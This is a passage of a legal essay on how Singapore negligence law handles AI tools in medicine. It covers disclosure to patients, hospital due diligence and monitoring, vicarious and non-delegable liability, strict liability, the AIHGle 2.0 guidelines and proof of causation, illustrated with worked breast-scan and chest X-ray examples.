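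In his 2023 interview with SMU City Perspectives, Chan thought negligence law would probably not require doctors to understand a model's intricacies or explain them to patients. He advised against "information dumping", by which he meant giving patients details that are irrelevant to them. The Singapore Court of Appeal had used almost the same phrase. It observed that if Hii's doctors had recited all 14 points, Hii might have accused them of failing to select what he needed.

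Chan also wanted patients to ask questions, such as whether doctors had used the tool for similar conditions and how safe and reliable it had proved. If the tool was new or experimental, they should ask about alternatives to AI, without ignoring AI's possible benefits.

This is practical advice, but it also has legal consequences under section 37. The number of earlier uses was immaterial in Hii's case. But if a patient tells her doctor she is worried about being among the first to have a scan read by a new tool, she has expressed a specific concern, and the number may be material to her. The same section supports Chan on technical detail, despite the minister's generous remark. A question about how a neural network is built matters only if the answer would help the patient decide whether to follow the doctor's advice.

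### A scan read with AI

Suppose an AI tool finds no cancer in a woman's breast scan. Her doctor looks at the images, agrees, and tells her the scan is clear and to come back in two years. Nobody tells her about the tool, and she turns out to have had cancer. The tool finds 90% of cancers in the groups its developers studied most, but a small trial suggests that it finds only 70% in women of her background.

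Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 in 1,000 such women have cancer and the tool correctly clears 90% of those without it. A clear result is wrong about once in 148 cases in her group, compared with once in 442 in the well-studied groups. The doctor's own reading should catch some of the missed cancers, but fewer if the doctor relied on the tool.

Whether the doctor had to tell her that AI was involved depends mostly on what the AI did. Under the Hii Chii Kok disclosure test, she would have to show that a reasonable patient would consider its involvement material to deciding whether to wait two years. That would be difficult if the doctor read the scan fully and used the tool as a second check, but easier if the tool largely settled the result. Section 37 would probably lead to the same answer for most patients. It could help her if her records showed that she had once objected to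 software reading her scans and the doctor ought to have reviewed those records.

Her complaint about the error rate is stronger. A reasonable patient would probably want to know that a clear result was less reassuring for women like her and that an ultrasound was available, though she did not need a table of sensitivities. A missed cancer is serious, and a risk of one in 148 is not remote.

Under the 2017 test, much then depends on whether the doctor knew about the small trial. A doctor who did not know would not be liable for the advice, but would have to justify relying on the tool without checking whether it suited this patient. Section 37 has no equivalent stage, though a judge could reach a similar result by treating the doctor's ignorance as a matter of diagnosis.

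The dispute over the statute also matters most here. Suppose the doctor's experts testify that nobody in their field discusses software error rates with patients. On Amirthalingam's reading, the doctor cannot rely on that opinion if a person in the patient's circumstances would reasonably have needed the information. On the workgroup's reading, the doctor might be able to rely on it if the experts had considered what such patients want and had a logical reason for leaving error rates out.

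Her complaint would be strongest if the tool had instead flagged the scan and the doctor had overruled it without telling her. With the same figures, the tool flags 112 women in 1,000, and 14 of those 112, or one in eight, have cancer. Hii's doctors had told him about his conflicting scans, and the judges relied on that in finding that they had advised him properly. By contrast, a doctor who presents a contested result as clear has hidden the uncertainty from the patient.

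Even so, doctors need not tell patients about every AI flag. If the highlighted spot was an old surgical scar, or an ultrasound had already ruled out a tumour, the disagreement was resolved before the doctor gave any advice, and mentioning it might only frighten the patient. Under either test, the doctor's reasons for dismissing the flag would show how much uncertainty remained.

She would also have to prove that not being told caused her harm. As Amirthalingam explains, this means showing that she would have refused the treatment or chosen an alternative. Many women would ask for an ultrasound if they heard that a tool had flagged a possible cancer, but few could prove that they would have done so if told only that software had helped to read a clear scan. Not telling her would not normally make the scan a battery (unlawful touching) either, because consent is valid in English law if the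 patient understands the nature of the procedure in broad terms.

### How much should doctors volunteer?

Under chapter 6.9 of AIHGle 2.0, Singapore's official guidance, doctors are expected to tell patients about AI when it significantly affects their medical management, but not to mention every tool. Software that only put the woman's scan in a queue would normally fall below that threshold, while a tool whose clear result helped to set a two-year wait would probably be above it.

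The Singapore Court of Appeal treated professional guidelines as useful but not necessarily decisive evidence of what is material, so the guidance does not settle what the law requires. The thresholds also differ. The one in AIHGle 2.0 depends on the effect on the patient's care, while the one in section 37 depends on the patient's decision, so a tool with little effect on care could still matter to a patient who had asked about it.

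The argument for going further is that patients cannot ask about a tool they have never heard of. Chan's advice relies on their questions, and section 37 gives extra protection to those who raise a concern, so the woman in the example benefits from neither, through no fault of her own. She might also object to AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Sidaway*, Lord Scarman argued in dissent that a patient's "circumstances, objectives and values" could properly lead to a different decision from the one doctors would recommend.

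The reply is that more disclosure can leave patients less informed. Hospitals use a lot of software, and a list of it would have made it harder for this woman to notice the one fact she needed, that the tool worked less well for women like her. Hearing only that "AI was used" would not have told her that. Explaining tools that made no difference also leaves less time to discuss the diagnosis and the alternatives.

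A short notice before the scan, stating that software helps to read the images and inviting questions, would take little effort and answer much of the first argument. Under section 37, the doctor would still have to tell the patient about the tool's weakness in her group, whether or not she asks, if a person in her circumstances would reasonably need that information.

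## When a hospital introduces an AI tool

A patient injured after a doctor relied on AI may have a better claim against the hospital than against the doctor. The hospital chose the tool, decided who would use it and was in the best position to check whether it worked. Suppose a Singapore hospital buys a tool for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays. The hospital X-rays 10,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have lung cancer. In the developer's trials, the tool flagged 90% of patients with cancer and cleared 90% of those without it.

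### From purchase to injury

In his interview with SMU City Perspectives, Chan advised hospitals to carry out due diligence on every AI tool before using it. Healthcare professionals should read the developer's materials thoroughly and ask the developer about anything unclear. For the X-ray tool, they might ask whether the trials used similar patients and X-ray machines, which images the tool handles badly, and how the developer will announce software changes. Berz cites research in which hospital AI models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

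The law expects a buyer to choose with reasonable care, but not to guarantee the result. In *Ng Huat Seng v Munib Mohammad Madni* (2017), a demolition contractor damaged the house next door, and the Singapore Court of Appeal found that the homeowners had taken reasonable care in choosing the contractor. A hospital knows far more about medicine than a homeowner knows about demolition, so a judge would expect it to ask harder questions before choosing an AI tool.

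Chan also recommends training for staff who use the tool. In 2023 Singapore had no mandatory training of this kind, only workshops and seminars. Staff would need to learn more than how to operate the tool because, as Berz notes, clinicians who use AI for decision support can become less vigilant about its errors.

His last step is for the hospital to monitor the tool's performance and review it regularly. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machines in the third year, and the tool, which learned from older images, now finds only 70% of cancers, missing 30 a year instead of 10. Nobody notices, because most flags are false alarms, which continue as before, so the yearly number of flags falls only from 1,080 to 1,060. To find the problem, the hospital would have to look up the tool's output for each patient later diagnosed with lung cancer.

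One of the 30 is a man whose doctor relied on a result that showed no cancer. By the time another doctor finds the cancer, it has spread.

Chan says reasonable care depends on the foreseeable risks, the potential harm, the cost of precautions, industry practice, and the purpose and benefits of the activity. Here, these factors favour the patient. The new machines were an obvious reason to retest the tool, a missed cancer can do grave harm, and looking up old results takes little effort. The hospital might still have been able to use the tool. Berz argues that a court may accept a known risk if the system's overall benefit is substantial and reasonable safeguards are in place. As a safeguard, radiologists could have read the cleared X-rays themselves until the developer fixed the tool.

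The Singapore Court of Appeal has already held a hospital liable for breaching its own duty to a patient through a poor system, in *Noor Azlin binte Abdul Rahman v Changi General Hospital Pte Ltd* (2019). The patient went to the emergency department in 2007 with chest pain, and an X-ray happened to show an opacity in her chest. According to Malay Mail, a respiratory specialist wrongly concluded that it was resolving or had resolved, and the hospital's system did not alert any of the six doctors who saw her later X-rays to the mistake. An unmonitored AI tool creates a similar weakness, and it can repeat the same error in many patients.

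### Liability for someone else's carelessness

Chan warned that a hospital that had done its due diligence could still be vicariously liable if an employee used the tool negligently. If a staff radiologist dismissed a flag without looking at the X-ray, the hospital's care in buying the tool would not be a defence. Howse Williams' *Liability of Hospitals, Day Procedure Centres and Medical Clinics* explains that courts once hesitated to apply vicarious liability to medical professionals because hospitals could not control how they used their skills. In 1942, however, the English Court of Appeal held a hospital authority liable for its radiographer's negligence.

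A hospital is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a wrong, and the AI tool cannot take the employee's place. Berz points out that AI systems are products, not employees, and that outside companies design and control them. If the radiologist used the tool properly and it still missed the cancer, no employee has committed a wrong, so the hospital is not vicariously liable.

Vicarious liability does not cover independent contractors in Singapore, as Asia Law Network notes. A patient treated by a self-employed specialist might therefore argue that the hospital had a non-delegable duty. Amirthalingam (2017), in *The Non-Delegable Duty*, describes this duty as a device for exceptional cases, in which the defendant has a special relationship with the claimant or has undertaken an exceptionally hazardous activity. The duty is controversial because the defendant pays without being personally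 at fault.

The leading Singapore case is *MCST Plan No 3322 v Tiong Aik Construction Pte Ltd* (2016), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal refused to impose such a duty on the builder and the architect of a condominium. The court set a two-stage test. The claimant must first bring the case within an established category, or show all the features that the UK Supreme Court identified in a case about a school swimming lesson. These include a vulnerable claimant in the defendant's care, no control by the claimant over how the defendant performs the duty, and a contractor who was negligent in the task the defendant had handed over. The court then considers whether the duty would be fair and reasonable in Singapore.

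Hospital patients fit this description much better than condominium owners. Malaysia's Federal Court has accepted the argument for private hospitals. CodeBlue's *Private Hospitals Also Liable For Medical Negligence (Part II)* reports that the court adopted the English judge Lord Dyson's reasoning that a hospital takes on the care, supervision and control of people with a special need of care. In that February 2024 decision, the court held by four to one that a private hospital was jointly liable with an anaesthetist for about RM2.1 million, according to Skrine's *Revisiting the Doctrine of Non-Delegable Duty of Care*. Tagal, in *Imposition Of A Non-Delegable Duty On Private Hospitals In Malaysia*, concludes that private hospitals are now likely to be liable for negligence by anyone they appoint to treat patients.

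The ruling came after Chan's chapter and does not bind Singapore judges. It makes Malaysian hospitals liable for the actions of more people, but someone must still have been negligent. That requirement is probably the simplest explanation of Chan's view that neither doctrine by itself supports strict liability for AI injuries.

Chan's view would be hardest to defend if a hospital let the tool clear X-rays with no doctor involved. The patient could argue that the hospital had delegated part of the patient's care to the developer, and so was liable if the developer had tested the tool carelessly. That argument is weaker if the tool only assists a radiologist, since buying equipment is not normally delegating care. Even if the argument succeeded, the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless.

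### Should hospitals pay without fault?

Chan's conclusion about existing doctrine leaves open whether Parliament should create strict liability, and he gave both sides in his interview. Some people favour strict liability because fault is so hard to establish in AI cases. Patients would have to show only that the practitioner's actions injured them. Others want to keep the fault requirement so that fear of legal consequences does not deter doctors and hospitals from using AI.

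Another argument for strict liability does not depend on the difficulty of proof. Even when the X-ray tool works as advertised, it misses ten cancers a year. If everyone was careful, those ten patients recover nothing in negligence, although they are harmed by a system that benefits other patients. Strict liability would make the hospital share their loss.

The innovation argument is strongest when it compares hospitals, because strict liability for AI injuries could favour the hospital that misses more cancers. Suppose radiologists working without the tool missed 15 of the 100 cancers. A hospital that adopted the tool would prevent five misses a year but might be strictly liable for the remaining ten. A hospital that rejected the tool would pay nothing for its 15 misses if its radiologists had been careful.

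That is a good reason not to single out AI, but it doesn't rule out all no-fault compensation. A scheme that covered missed cancers however they happened would treat the two hospitals alike, though it would cost far more. It is also unclear how many hospitals strict liability would deter, since they could buy insurance or negotiate for the developer to share the cost.

Strict liability would also help patients less than it first appears. They would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove that the missed cancer left them worse off.

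### What the official guidelines prove

The 2021 version of AIHGle, Singapore's official guidelines, dealt mainly with AI medical devices, according to the OECD. It advised developers and "implementers". Chan's 2026 article, which first appeared online before the guidelines were revised, also treats doctors and hospitals together as implementers.

AIHGle 2.0, the version of 10 March 2026, sets out separate responsibilities for developers such as manufacturers, "deployers" (healthcare organisations) and "users" (healthcare professionals), according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in Healthcare Guidelines* (2026). The distinction would help the lung cancer patient, because retesting the tool after a change of X-ray machines is naturally a deployer's job, and an individual radiologist might not have the data to do it.

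The guidelines are not legally binding, but Chan described the 2021 version as an important reference point. Such guidelines can inform the standard of care by showing what a hospital should have known. If official guidance recommends that hospitals assess and reduce the risks of an AI tool, a hospital can hardly say that nobody foresaw them. The guidance may also show that a precaution was practicable, or that responsible professionals already took it.

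English courts already use clinical guidelines like this. Berz says a doctor who follows guidance from NICE will ordinarily have strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guidance is demonstrably flawed. If a doctor departs from it without explanation, the judge may infer negligence. A Singapore judge could treat AIHGle 2.0 similarly, but may find it less decisive than a NICE recommendation about a particular device. This is because AIHGle 2.0 covers every kind of AI in healthcare.

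A departure from the guidelines would also have to be relevant to the injury. Failing to tell patients about the tool would not alone explain why the tool missed a tumour, but failing to monitor it might. Compliance would not be a complete defence either. A hospital might review the tool once a year as planned, but if radiologists complained about missed tumours in the second month, a reasonable hospital would not wait for the next review.

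The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Emerging regulatory policy issues* calls AIHGle a "living document" that will be updated periodically. Judges assess care by what people knew at the time, so the relevant version should be the one in force when the hospital acted.

AIHGle 2.0 also distinguishes levels of human oversight. A doctor who checks every output can catch individual errors, but when staff only supervise a tool that runs on its own, the hospital depends much more on testing and alarms. A judge would therefore ask whether the hospital chose a level of oversight that suited the risk, and whether staff had time to provide it.

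The guidelines also require care with AI to be no worse than care without it. The X-ray tool met that standard at first, with 10 missed cancers against the radiologists' 15, and failed it once the misses rose to 30. But even some of the first ten patients whose cancers the tool missed may have had tumours that a radiologist working alone would have seen. If the standard protected each of them, the hospital would be responsible however careful it had been, which would come close to strict liability. The standard fits Chan's fault-based approach better if it compares groups of patients, provided the hospital also checks for groups in which the tool does badly. A hospital that did not measure its own error rate before buying the tool would struggle to show that it had complied.

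### Proving a case against an opaque tool

The lung cancer patient has to prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. He cannot tell from a wrong result whether the cause was the new machines, a software update or the tool's ordinary error rate, and the hospital and the developer hold most of the information he would need to find out.

A judge can sometimes infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen if people took care. Berz thinks judges will rarely be able to do this with AI, because even well-tested systems produce false results and several organisations may control them. A patient can better prove breach by showing that the hospital failed to check the tool, which doesn't require knowing how the tool works.

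Causation is harder to prove. A tool restored to its original performance would still have missed ten cancers a year. The failure to monitor therefore accounts for 20 of the 30 misses, which gives this patient a two-in-three chance of being among the 20. If misses had risen only to 18, the chance would be 8 in 18, or 44%, which is too low to show that the failure probably caused his missed diagnosis. On statistics alone, he can prove causation only if the number of misses more than doubled.

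Berz discusses an English case about contraceptive pills in which the court considered a similar "doubling of the risk" test, but stresses that judges are reluctant to decide one person's case on population statistics. The stored X-ray could provide more direct evidence. An expert could run a corrected version of the tool on it to see whether it flags the tumour, even if nobody can explain the tool's output. A radiologist could also say whether the tumour was visible. The patient would then have to show that earlier treatment would have given him a better outcome.

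All of this depends on the hospital having kept the X-ray, the tool's output and a record of which software version it used. If these are missing, Berz would have the judge draw an adverse inference, resolving some of the uncertainty against the party who should have kept the evidence. She relies on *Keefe*, where an employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the English Court of Appeal viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln* the judge drew no such inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

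The patient would therefore need to show that the hospital had a duty to keep the record, and that the duty existed partly to protect against this kind of gap. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a cancer discovered a year later. In Singapore, where AIHGle is not binding, the patient would probably have to rely on the ordinary duty to keep proper medical records. A strong inference from a deleted log might support a finding that the doctor ignored a warning, but not that chemotherapy would have worked.

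Records will matter more as hospitals let AI act without waiting for approval. *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How* (Tan, August 2026) lists questions that Singapore's hospitals must ask about such systems, including "Can we reconstruct what happened?" If software cancels a follow-up scan by itself, there are no doctor's notes to explain the decision, so the log may be the only evidence.

### How far the alternatives depart from Chan

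Berz would move part of the responsibility from doctors to the institutions that design, approve and endorse AI, though doctors would still have to justify their own decisions. The English health service lists 29 steps for adopting an AI tool, 20 of them legally necessary, and no doctor could complete them alone. Berz's position is close to that of Chan, who also expects hospitals to investigate and monitor their tools and keeps fault as the basis of liability.

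She goes further than Chan's published conclusions in her detailed use of adverse inferences and in the alternatives she would consider if those inferences fail. Where opacity makes it impractical to trace an injury to anyone, she suggests that no-fault compensation, or liability proportional to each party's contribution, might work better in defined areas. She accepts that such broad changes would probably need legislation. Chan's claim that existing doctrines do not create strict liability is compatible with that.

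Schweikart (2021) is more doubtful about traditional tort law, because AI's opacity and uncertainty about its training data make liability hard to assess. The article's possible changes include legal personhood for AI, a new standard of care and common enterprise liability, which would treat the doctor, hospital and manufacturer as a single group. A patient would not have to work out which of them was at fault. Common enterprise liability departs much further from Chan's approach, since a careful hospital could end up paying for a developer's mistake.

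A different objection is that negligence law cannot regulate clinical AI by itself, even if judges apply it perfectly. It takes effect only after an injury, and only if the patient discovers what happened and can afford to sue. Most of the 20 extra patients whose cancers the X-ray tool missed each year would never learn that a change of machines was the cause. One successful claim might lead the hospital to retest the tool, but a regulator could require the test before anyone was harmed. Chan would probably accept much of this, since he told SMU City Perspectives that governments could help make AI safe by issuing guidelines. He would have to support more than guidelines if hospitals ignored them and too few patients sued to make hospitals change.
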